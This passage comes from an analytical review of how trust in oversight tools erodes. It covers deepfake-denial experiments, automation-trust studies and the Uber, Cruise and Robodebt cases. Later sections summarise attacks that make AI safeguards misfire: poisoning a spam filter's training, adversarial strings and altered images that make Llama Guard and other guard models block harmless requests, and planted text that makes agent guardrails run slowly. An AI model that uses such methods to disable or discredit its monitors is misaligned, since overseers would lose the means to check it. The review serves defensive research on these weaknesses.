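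Silence is a weak baseline, so in October 2021 Schiff and colleagues used text reports to compare the false claim that appeals to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Among 2,996 participants, the false claim did 0.10 standard deviations better than the apology. The plain denial fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment does not settle whether liars gain anything from the existence of fakes that a plain denial would not already give them. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claim than after the apology. One possible reason is that an apology confirms what journalists reported and so raises trust in them.

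### A larger effect for video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, disagree that video is safe from false denials. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized.

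Participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The difference is about one standard deviation, more than four times the largest gain in the table above. Grohmann and colleagues also used the appeal to general uncertainty, which had failed against video in both American experiments.

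Much of the disagreement probably comes from comparing the lie with an apology, since a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the charge. The gap in ratings therefore combines the benefit of lying with the harm of confessing, and the two cannot be separated without a group in which the politician stayed silent. Grohmann and colleagues acknowledge that such a group would be useful. In their analysis, participants' suspicion that the video was manipulated accounted for only about 0.20 of the 1.22 points separating the two groups. They measured that suspicion with a single question, which may understate its role, but the confession is a likely source of much of the rest.

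This can't be the whole explanation, because in the American experiment with text reports the lie did only 0.10 standard deviations better than an apology. The kind of scandal may matter too. Apologising for an offensive remark may win back some respect, but someone who apologises for being drunk in a legislature has admitted to being unfit for work, and fitness for work is what the German participants were rating.

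The deepfake claim also changed how people judged the video itself. Participants rated the two clips at 5.21 and 4.12 after the claim, against 4.09 and 3.32 after the apology, on a scale where 1 meant not manipulated, 4 undecided and 7 manipulated. The apology again complicates the comparison, since a politician who apologises is also confirming that the video is real. Yet even just after the person in the first clip had apologised for what it showed, participants were on average undecided about whether the genuine video was real. Grohmann and colleagues had given everyone a definition of deepfakes before asking for ratings, which may have made both groups more suspicious.

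Unfamiliar videos may also be easier to deny. Grohmann and colleagues note that American participants found half of the clips in the earlier experiments somewhat familiar, and that people tend to believe information more readily when they have seen it before. The researchers chose American politicians for a German audience partly to avoid this effect. The choice also removed party loyalty as a factor, and participants could not vote for these politicians and had no experience of their work.

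Their sample was small and unusual. Students made up 62.6% of it, the average age was about 30, and the researchers recruited through social media and a survey exchange. Young people who spend time online may know more about deepfakes than the average American adult did in 2021, and so find the excuse more believable, though this is a guess. Nearly three years also passed between the first American experiment and the German one, and in that time people in general could have learned more about deepfakes and come to find the excuse more believable.

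The German result is good evidence that calling a video a deepfake can help a politician more than confessing, even when the video is genuine. It is still unclear whether the claim helps more than silence. Silence is the more useful comparison for people who rely on recordings as evidence, because someone willing to lie probably would not have confessed.

Neither team told participants what a deepfake detector had found or whether the recording carried a signed record of its origin. The experiments therefore measure the liar's dividend when people have no working tool to consult. A follow-up experiment could show some participants a detector's verdict and also give some of them a report that the detector is unreliable. That would show how much a liar gains by discrediting the detector first, which the formula from Darapaneni and colleagues can only estimate.

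### Reports of hacking and failure

Attackers who target the system itself want people to doubt all of its results. Shandler, DeMattee and Schneier (2025), in *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, surveyed more than 3,000 US voters before and after the 2024 presidential election. They showed one group realistic but fictional news reports of cyberattacks on election systems, a second group reports of attacks on unrelated infrastructure such as the power grid, and a third group neutral material.

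Reports of cyberattacks lowered trust in the election among supporters of both candidates, and most among those whose candidate lost. Reports about the power grid lowered it too. The effect was largest among voters who had used digital voting machines, whose belief in the accuracy of the count fell by nearly twice as much as that of people who had voted by mail. Shandler and colleagues think that using a machine made the threat feel personal. But voters were not randomly assigned to machines or mail ballots, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The article was written for general readers while the study was under peer review, and it does not report how much trust fell on average.

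If the spillover from the power grid is real, news that somebody had broken one watermark detector might be enough to discredit another, even if no attacker had found a flaw in the second. Engineers who know that the two detectors work differently should be harder to mislead this way than the public.

Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025) tested how a faked failure that involved no hacking affected trust in government, in *False failures, real distrust*. In June 2023 they showed people AI-generated pictures of a collapsed bridge, set in Detroit for 303 American participants and in the west of Singapore for 310 Singaporeans. They then asked participants how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing". Americans who saw the picture averaged 3.48, against 3.19 for those who did not, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations that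 only just reached statistical significance. In Singapore the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, no real difference.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the contrast to polarised politics and media in the United States and to higher trust in institutions in Singapore. That is plausible, though two countries are too few to establish it. The control group saw nothing, so any bad news about a bridge, true or false, might have had the same effect.

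By contrast, *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust* (2024) found that people who were shown simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure did not lose trust in the government's ability to protect them. In the United States, trust rose because the attacks made people angry. This need not contradict Shandler and colleagues, because a voter can be angry at the hackers and rally behind the government but still doubt the voting machine.

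Anger at an attacker could also protect an oversight tool. A company that can show that somebody sabotaged its monitor might lose less trust than one whose monitor failed on its own. If so, companies would have another reason to blame critics for real flaws in their tools, as Voatz did.

### Distrust without belief

People can lose confidence in a system even if they reject the accusation against it. Lyons and Workman (2022) showed this in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans*, an experiment with 2,111 Americans in November 2021. They wrote news articles in which an elected official remarked on a fall in "roll-off", the number of voters who mark some contests on a ballot and leave others blank. It had supposedly dropped from 71,498 in 2004 to 550 in 2020 in the official's state. In two articles the official only pointed out the drop, and in two others the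 official also alleged that the opposing party had rigged the voting machines. A fifth article, for comparison, was about cooking.

The explicit accusation persuaded mainly people who already disliked the accused party. Democrats' average agreement that Republicans had rigged the machines rose from 1.90 to 2.59, and Republicans' agreement that Democrats were responsible for the drop rose from 3.26 to 3.51. Supporters of the accused party generally did not believe the accusation, but they also lost confidence in elections, including in the accuracy of voting machines and the security of ballots. Lyons and Workman suggest that such accusations may make people more cynical in general.

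Merely pointing out the drop had no effect, although Lyons and Workman warn that their hint may have been too subtle for readers to notice.

The formula for belief in the previous section does not account for this reaction, because it assumes that people lose confidence in a tool only to the extent that they believe the report against it. If managers react as these voters did, a company could establish that a log was forged and its managers could still trust the monitor less than before. None of the experiments here tested managers, who may be less prone to this reaction because they can examine the evidence themselves.

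Repeating false claims of fraud seems to add little to their effect. *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) tested real Twitter posts in which prominent Republicans, including Donald Trump, made unfounded claims of fraud after the 2018 midterms. The 4,283 American participants saw unrelated posts, four posts alleging fraud, or eight. Four posts lowered confidence in elections by 0.147 standard deviations and eight by 0.168, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Confidence fell mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Many participants had presumably heard such claims before, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing a few more.

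Even a fall as small as 0.147 standard deviations can matter when opinion is evenly divided. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from September 2024 in which 57% of Americans were very or somewhat confident about the integrity of the election. If confidence follows a bell curve, a fall of that size would reduce the figure to about 51%. This conversion is rough, and it assumes that an effect measured minutes after people read four posts would last.

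### Whether corrections work

Studies by Schiff and colleagues and by Berlinski and colleagues seem to disagree about whether fact-checking helps. In one of Schiff and colleagues' American experiments on false denials, some participants also read a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim. The appeal to uncertainty gained the politician 0.08 standard deviations without the fact-check, a result on the border of significance, but the gain disappeared when participants read it. Berlinski and colleagues followed the four posts alleging fraud with four posts from news organisations that corrected them. Confidence in elections was still 0.092 standard deviations lower than in the group that saw unrelated posts, and the improvement over seeing the accusations alone was not statistically significant.

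The two corrections may have been about equally strong. The first undid roughly 0.08 standard deviations of damage and the second about 0.055, but the first had much less to undo. Given these estimates, Berlinski and colleagues' finding is compatible with a correction that repairs about a third of the harm and with one that does nothing. The tasks also differed, and correcting a claim about one politician's remark is probably easier than restoring confidence in a whole electoral system.

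*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* found that giving Republicans accurate information produced a substantial and lasting increase in their general confidence in US elections and in their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud. It contrasts this result with earlier studies that had failed to bring Republicans' beliefs about elections into line with the evidence. Warnings in advance can also help. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), an experiment with 4,293 registered voters, AI-written messages reduced belief in election rumours for at least a week.

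All these corrections relied on the accusation being false. None of the experiments tested a message defending a system with a real flaw.

### Opinions and decisions

People lost confidence in the system after reading the accusations, but the researchers did not find effects on everything they measured. Lyons and Workman found no clear effect on satisfaction with democracy or on willingness to donate money for better election security. Berlinski and colleagues found no fall in support for democracy itself.

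*Trust in Government or in Technology* comes closer to testing a choice about a tool. It described a fictional country called Mancosia to 1,492 people, varied whether the description encouraged trust or distrust in the government or in its internet voting technology, and measured whether people intended to vote online. But each person was choosing whether to use a service that would keep running without them, whereas a platform deciding whether to keep a watermark detector decides for all its users.

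Another difference is that participants in these surveys typically saw a claim once and answered questions about it within minutes, whereas a company can take days to check a report before acting on it. Schiff and colleagues note that their design put the scandal and the denial almost side by side, which may overstate the effect outside the laboratory. But a manager who must decide the same afternoon whether to switch off a monitor is in much the same position as the participants, with one alarming report and no time to investigate.

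## How trust changes after automated systems fail

Participants in the survey experiments only read about failures. In research on automation, people work with a machine, watch it make mistakes, and then show how much they still trust it, sometimes with their own earnings at stake. Their position is closer to that of someone who uses an oversight tool every day. The failures of self-driving cars and of a government debt system also show how regulators and owners reacted over several years, which laboratory studies cannot show.

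### After people see a machine err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which Cameron University students used an automated aid to help judge whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even if it was reliable. Students who knew why the aid might make mistakes trusted it more and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. Explaining a tool's errors can therefore preserve trust in an unreliable tool as well as a reliable one.

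Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would give up an algorithm that outperformed them. Their five experiments had 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business school applicants had done as students. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own accuracy or the model's on ten more forecasts.

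The model made more accurate forecasts than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business school task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Even so, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In the first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among those who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing a human forecaster make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of four experiments. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it.

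Part of this loss of confidence was justified. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was still far too high, and only about 9 from themselves. Their mistake was to bet on the model less often even when they expected it to get more exact answers than they would. Among people with that expectation, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

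If managers have similar expectations of an oversight tool, a supplier that presents the tool as nearly perfect helps attackers, because the first visible error will come as a shock. But the participants could always turn to a human forecaster. A platform that drops an automated content filter can likewise return to human moderators, at extra expense. A company whose monitor reads 100,000 agent actions a day has no human substitute, so its managers may be slower to abandon it.

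Dietvorst and colleagues also noticed that participants bet on the model more readily when the alternative was another person's forecasts rather than their own. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this difference because it comes from comparing separate experiments. If the difference is real, the reviewers whose judgement a tool duplicates may be the first to reject it.

The effect has mostly held up in repeated tests. Similar studies run before the first airline experiment had found weaker results, so Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,036 people and found the effect again. In the smaller original, however, participants who had seen the model beat them were not significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. The literature review in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites several other teams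 who found that bad advice reduces reliance on an algorithm more than on a human adviser, and one team that found no such gap when the algorithm could learn. It also lists tasks for which people prefer an algorithm from the start, such as making numerical estimates.

### False alarms and misses

An attacker can discredit a tool by causing false alarms or misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared the two kinds of error in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the trials. One group worked alone, and the other three had an aid that gave an audible alert when it detected a failure.

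| Aid | Its errors in 80 trials | Average time to respond to a failure | Detection score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | None | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms detected failures less accurately and more slowly than students with no aid, but those whose aid missed failures did about as well as the unaided group.

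The students whose aid gave false alarms agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, but took 1.69 seconds to respond to them, compared with 0.37 seconds in the group whose aid never gave a false alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the slower students checked the gauge before acting. Axelsson had conjectured that security staff stop caring about alarms once most are false. In this experiment 44% were false, and the students still responded to alarms but gained nothing from the aid.

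False alarms also made the students distrust the aid when it was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they didn't need to check the gauge unless it sounded an alarm. But they steered the ball worse than students with a perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as unreliable. Later experiments found a more even pattern, in which false alarms and misses each mainly harm one kind of trust but also harm the other.

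If reviewers of an AI monitor react in the same way, an attacker who triggers many false alarms could make them doubt its clean results as well as its alarms. The misses may also have been easier to notice in the laboratory than at work. The screen flashed red or green after every trial to show students whether their own response was right, whereas a company may never learn what its monitor missed. Each group had only seven or eight people in the final analysis, and no student could switch the aid off. The experiment measured how badly people work with a noisy tool, which may give an institution a reason to drop it, but did not test whether an institution would.

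### Errors by current AI

Generative AI makes stranger mistakes than a gauge alarm does. A model may write a long program correctly and then miscount the letters in a word. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such mistakes. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. For each participant, one, three or five of the attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

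People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21. Someone who expected the same failure rate to continue, and cared only about average earnings, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively. Between one failure and five, bids fell by 6 cents, while the tool's record would have justified a fall of 20. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill. Every group saw at least one failure, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a first failure.

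Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to do more harm because they are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference. Their survey did show a small effect on how useful people expected AI to be. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) includes the abstract of a study that found more firmly that people read too much into AI failures on tasks humans find easy. Results from Lu and colleagues' bird experiment, which used a conventional image classifier, were in the same direction.

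These results may differ because the diagram experiment made the pattern of errors easy to learn. Participants saw the tasks in order of difficulty, followed by a summary, so they could work out that the tool failed on simple diagrams and plan around that. An attacker who publicises one absurd mistake by a content filter gives the audience no such pattern. I expect the absurd example to do more harm in that setting, but nobody has tested this on an oversight tool.

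Errors affect blame differently from reliance. The Journal of Marketing's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) reports that consumers forgive an algorithm used in marketing more readily than a person who makes the same kind of mistake. Longoni and colleagues explain that people hold an algorithm less responsible for the harm. A manager could easily be less angry at a faulty monitor than at a careless employee, but quicker to stop relying on it.

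### From one system to the next

A company can replace a discredited tool, unless people assume that the new one has the same fault. Longoni and colleagues studied this assumption in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, people read a news story about the state of Arkansas cutting a disabled woman's weekly care from 56 hours to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

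The gap also appeared among people who worked or had trained in computing or high technology (5.30 against 4.78), and in another experiment it did not depend on how participants scored on a test of AI knowledge. Longoni and colleagues think the gap arises because people see algorithms as all alike. Participants agreed more strongly that algorithms in different agencies resemble one another (5.60) than that human officials do (4.46). When the researchers told participants that different contractors had built the systems and that the systems had very little in common, the rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person. It also fell when a human would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help.

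Parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes were asked about applying for family benefits from a state that used an algorithm, while others read about a human's mistakes and were asked about a state that used a human. The algorithm group was less willing to apply. The algorithm in these experiments that most resembled an oversight tool was one that a police department used to monitor and prevent child abuse. After reading about its failure, participants rated their trust in another police department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 when both departments relied on a human.

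These comparisons do not show how far trust in the second algorithm fell, because every participant had read about a failure. Some of the gap may be distrust that people already had, especially in the police experiment, where many may dislike the idea of using an algorithm whatever its record. The experiments do show that people expect more trouble from the next algorithm than from the next official, and that information easily changes this expectation.

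Longoni and colleagues regard the assumption that different agencies' systems are similar as mostly unfounded, because agencies buy or build them separately. The assumption may be more reasonable for AI oversight. If two companies' monitors use the same underlying language model, an input that fools one may well fool the other. A supplier that responds to a scandal by saying its product is different should be able to explain how it differs.

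### Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it identified an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The human operator, who was there to catch such failures, was watching a phone.

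So Uber had weakened a safeguard to reduce false alarms, with no attacker involved.

The first public account of the crash was too favorable to Uber. Within days, Tempe's police chief said the crash would have been hard to avoid, but a police report in June concluded that an attentive operator could have avoided it. By then Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing in the state and Uber had closed its operation there. Uber resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December, and two years later agreed to sell its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora.

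Arizona's governor treated the failure as Uber's, and the state did not turn against self-driving cars in general. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept operating near Phoenix and launched a paid service there in December 2018, less than nine months after Herzberg's death. By contrast, participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments tended to blame the whole category.

### Cruise in San Francisco

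The second case began on 2 October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told reporters about the first part and left out the dragging. It met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, and the two sides later disagreed about whether the officials had seen the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, that poor internet connections had probably interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators.

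The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November.

The timing only partly separates the effect of the crash from the effect of the company's account of it. The taxis kept running for three weeks while officials knew about the collision, so Cruise did not lose its permits because of the collision alone. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the same department had only asked the company to halve its fleet. But when officials learned about the dragging, they discovered a dangerous fault and an omission at the same time. Cruise might have lost its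 permits for dragging an injured person even if it had reported everything on the first day.

The later penalties were for how Cruise reported the crash. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition, so the injury was at most one cause of that decision.

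Waymo had the same kind of California permit as Cruise and kept it. State regulators approved its expansion to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco in March 2024, just over four months after Cruise's suspension. Waymo's cars had failures too. The company recalled software in 2024 after two of them hit the same towed truck and another hit a utility pole, and again in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said it had contacted the federal regulator the same day, and the regulator opened an investigation. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, paused its driverless tests after a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025, recalled the software and resumed testing.

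Regulators may have treated Waymo and Zoox differently from Cruise because the two companies reported their failures and repaired them. But their crashes were also less severe than Cruise's, and Waymo had a longer record of safe driving. Three companies are too few to tell these explanations apart, though the comparison does show that regulators don't withdraw a system after every serious failure.

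### What the surveys recorded

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, regularly surveys about 1,000 American adults or drivers on how they feel about riding in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | A year before the Uber death |
| Late 2017 | 63% | Three months before it |
| April 2018 | 73% | One month after it |
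| January 2019 | 71% | Ten months after it |
| Early 2022 | 55% | Before the Cruise injury |
| January 2023 | 68% | Nine months before it |
| January 2024 | 66% | Three months after it |
| Early 2025 | 61% | After Cruise had closed its robotaxi service |

Fear rose by ten points between the surveys taken before and after the Uber death, which is more than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. But five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, crashed in California and killed its driver. The April survey followed heavy news coverage of both deaths, and there was no comparison group of Americans who had missed the news, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from each crash.

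The figures also change a great deal without a famous crash. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017 and rose by 13 between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, before the Cruise injury. Attributing the whole rise in 2018 to the Uber crash assumes that opinion would otherwise have stayed the same, which it rarely did. A better study would interview the same people shortly before and after an incident and compare those who had heard about it with those who had not, although people who follow such news may differ from those who don't.

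Nothing in the table looks like a collapse of public trust. After the Uber death, the share who were not afraid fell from 37% to 27%, which is a real loss, but most of the country had already been afraid. After the Cruise injury, national fear was two points lower than a year earlier. San Franciscans may have reacted more strongly than the country as a whole, but a national sample of 1,000 includes too few of them to tell. Cruise's business did collapse, and regulators and its owner ended it within 15 months of the injury.

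### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme was an automated oversight tool that the government eventually abandoned, although it checked people rather than AI. It looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals, so the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight.

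That method fails for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits in the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of the claim. The government demanded repayment from people who could not prove such figures wrong, which sometimes required payslips from years before.

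The government expanded the automated version in 2016, and newspapers were reporting false debts by the end of that year. A Senate committee recommended suspending the scheme in June 2017, but ministers kept it running for more than two years. In November 2019, facing a case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful and stopped relying on the method. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the legal problem as early as 2014.

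The tool therefore stayed in use for almost three years after accurate public criticism of a serious flaw. This was probably partly because false positives made little work for the government, since the accused had to disprove them. A company that has to pay its own staff to review every alarm from a monitor notices the expense of false alarms at once. Ministers also had a motive to defend the scheme, because savings in the budget depended on it.

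Michigan had a similar experience with software that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. Longoni and colleagues recount that it wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents, and that the state seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds. One news story from their experiments describes a couple who went bankrupt after the state fined the husband $10,000. Michigan later reversed the charges and repaid them $6,000.

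## Technical attacks that make a safeguard misfire

Robodebt produced false accusations without any attack, because its method was wrong from the start. Computer scientists have shown that an outsider can also cause false positives in a working tool, including a spam filter and, more recently, the safeguards around AI models.

### A spam filter that learned from its attackers

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They wrote that "enough false positives force the victim to disable the spam filter", or at least to keep searching the spam folder for lost messages, so the victim sees more spam either way.

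Their paper separates attacks by the errors they cause. Integrity attacks cause false negatives, which let spam into the inbox, while availability attacks cause false positives, which keep legitimate mail out. A spammer can also benefit from false positives, because a user who loses legitimate mail may switch the filter off, and then all spam gets through.

The spam filter SpamBayes learns which words are typical of spam from the mail its owner receives, and an organisation might retrain it every week. Anyone who can send the organisation mail can therefore influence the training. In one study, researchers added correctly labelled spam containing words that also appear in legitimate mail, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When these messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

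The 1% figure understates how much the attacker contributed, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as much text as the original training set. An administrator who checked message sizes might have noticed the attack, though Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such a check.

They also tested a narrower attack, in which a company wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid and so needs the customer's filter to stay on. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

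One of their defences rejects harmful training messages. It trains small trial filters with and without each message, compares their errors on correctly labelled mail, and leaves the message out if it makes the results much worse. In a small trial, this caught every message from the broad attack and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack because the damage falls on a message that has not arrived yet, so the comparison cannot measure it.

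A second defence recalculated the scores at which the filter labels a message as spam. Legitimate mail no longer went into the spam category, but the filter now labelled almost all spam "unsure", so it would have filtered out very little.

A company that retrains an AI monitor on user reports or fresh traffic exposes it to the same kind of attack. The company can use the rejection test if it keeps a set of examples whose labels it trusts. If it never retrains the monitor on outside data, an attacker has to cause errors through the material the monitor checks.

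### Harmless requests that AI safeguards refuse

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao mainly targeted Llama Guard, a series of Meta models that label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. In the April 2025 version of the paper, a meaningless string of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of harmless requests, which ranged from general questions to programming tasks.

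That result assumed that the attacker had the model's parameters, which Meta publishes, and could insert text into another person's requests. Inserting the text is harder than getting the parameters. The paper suggests that an attacker could break into the software that stores a user's prompt templates, or trick the user into installing a malicious template. Someone with that much access could instead make the software stop working, but false refusals are less conspicuous.

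*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not require altering anyone's requests. It targets guard models that check images together with text. The attacker alters harmless pictures in ways people are not meant to notice, posts them online, and waits for people to upload them to an AI service. The attacker does not know what those people will ask. The researchers simulated this with everyday photographs and ten realistic requests for each.

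| Safeguard tested | What the attacker had | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Its parameters, and a way into the user's requests | 82–99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its answers only, and a way into the user's requests | 51–87% |
| GPT-4o's own refusals | Its answers only, and a way into the user's requests | 12–16% |
| Four image-and-text guards | The parameters of the guard under attack | 76–86% |
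| The same four guards | The parameters of one of the other three | 1–4% |

Access to the target guard's parameters matters a great deal, since pictures made for one guard almost never worked on another, probably because the guards process images differently. Shi and colleagues note that this suits an attacker who runs a competing service, whose own guard would be unaffected. Defenders can also use this to check suspicious alarms. If a second, unrelated guard does not flag a picture, the first may be misfiring.

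Simple countermeasures did not solve the problem. Compressing the pictures lowered the attack's success rate against one guard from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61%. For text, Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing defences. Both made the attack less successful, but they left the guards catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagging more than 10% of normal ones.

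Newer versions of Llama Guard were no better at resisting the attack. When the string appeared at a random point in the request, the first version blocked 53.5% of harmless requests and the third blocked 83.5%. Zhang, Xiong and Mao attribute this to developers' lack of attention to induced false positives. Developers usually test whether harmful material gets past a guard, and a guard can improve on that measure while becoming easier to trick into blocking harmless requests.

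The number of requests that fail depends on how often people submit altered pictures, as well as on the success rate per picture. In the earlier cost example, the monitor stopped paying for itself at 341 extra false alarms per 100,000 actions. If four in five altered pictures set off a guard, about one in every 235 requests would have to include an altered picture to reach that rate. The attacker cannot make people choose those pictures, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how many people would.

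### Delay instead of false alarms

Some guardrails for AI agents use a language model to reason about each action before the agent carries it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such guardrails too slow to be useful. They planted text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and this text caused the guardrail to write 13 to 63 times as much analysis as usual. The attack worked on guardrails built on several large developers' models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini.

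In complete agent systems, the worst delay was 148 times the normal one, and a single check took more than 12 minutes. The average delay for the same form of attack was about eight times the normal one.

An operator could set a time limit on the guardrail, but would then have to decide whether to block or allow the action when time runs out. Blocking it stops legitimate work, while allowing it effectively suspends the guardrail for that action, even though no one has lost trust in the guardrail.

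Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggested that reasoning helps a model resist nonsensical strings, which might explain GPT-4o's better results. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable guardrails can take even longer, because they follow the planted text more faithfully. So a company that switches to a guardrail that reasons more may get fewer induced false alarms but longer delays.

None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Zhou and colleagues could not see the output of the guardrails in commercial coding agents, so they used an open-source agent. The results are good evidence that these weaknesses exist in several designs, but a poor guide to how often an attack would work on a large developer's private system.

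### How a watermark detector reaches a verdict

A false alarm from a watermark detector can do a different kind of harm, because it wrongly attributes text to a particular source. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely studied family of text watermarks. Before the language model generates each token (a word or piece of a word), a secret key and the last few tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into "green" and "red" tokens. The model then favours green tokens, but too slightly for readers to notice.

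Someone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens in a text and γ is the green share of the vocabulary, the detector calculates

z = (number of green tokens − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Gloaguen and colleagues count a text as watermarked if z is above 4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token text must contain at least 75 green tokens to be flagged. Ordinary writing of that length would contain about 50, and would reach 75 by chance about once in 30,000 texts.

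A high count is therefore strong evidence that the wording follows the key's pattern, but weaker evidence that the developer's model wrote the text, because someone else may have copied the pattern or edited text that already had it.

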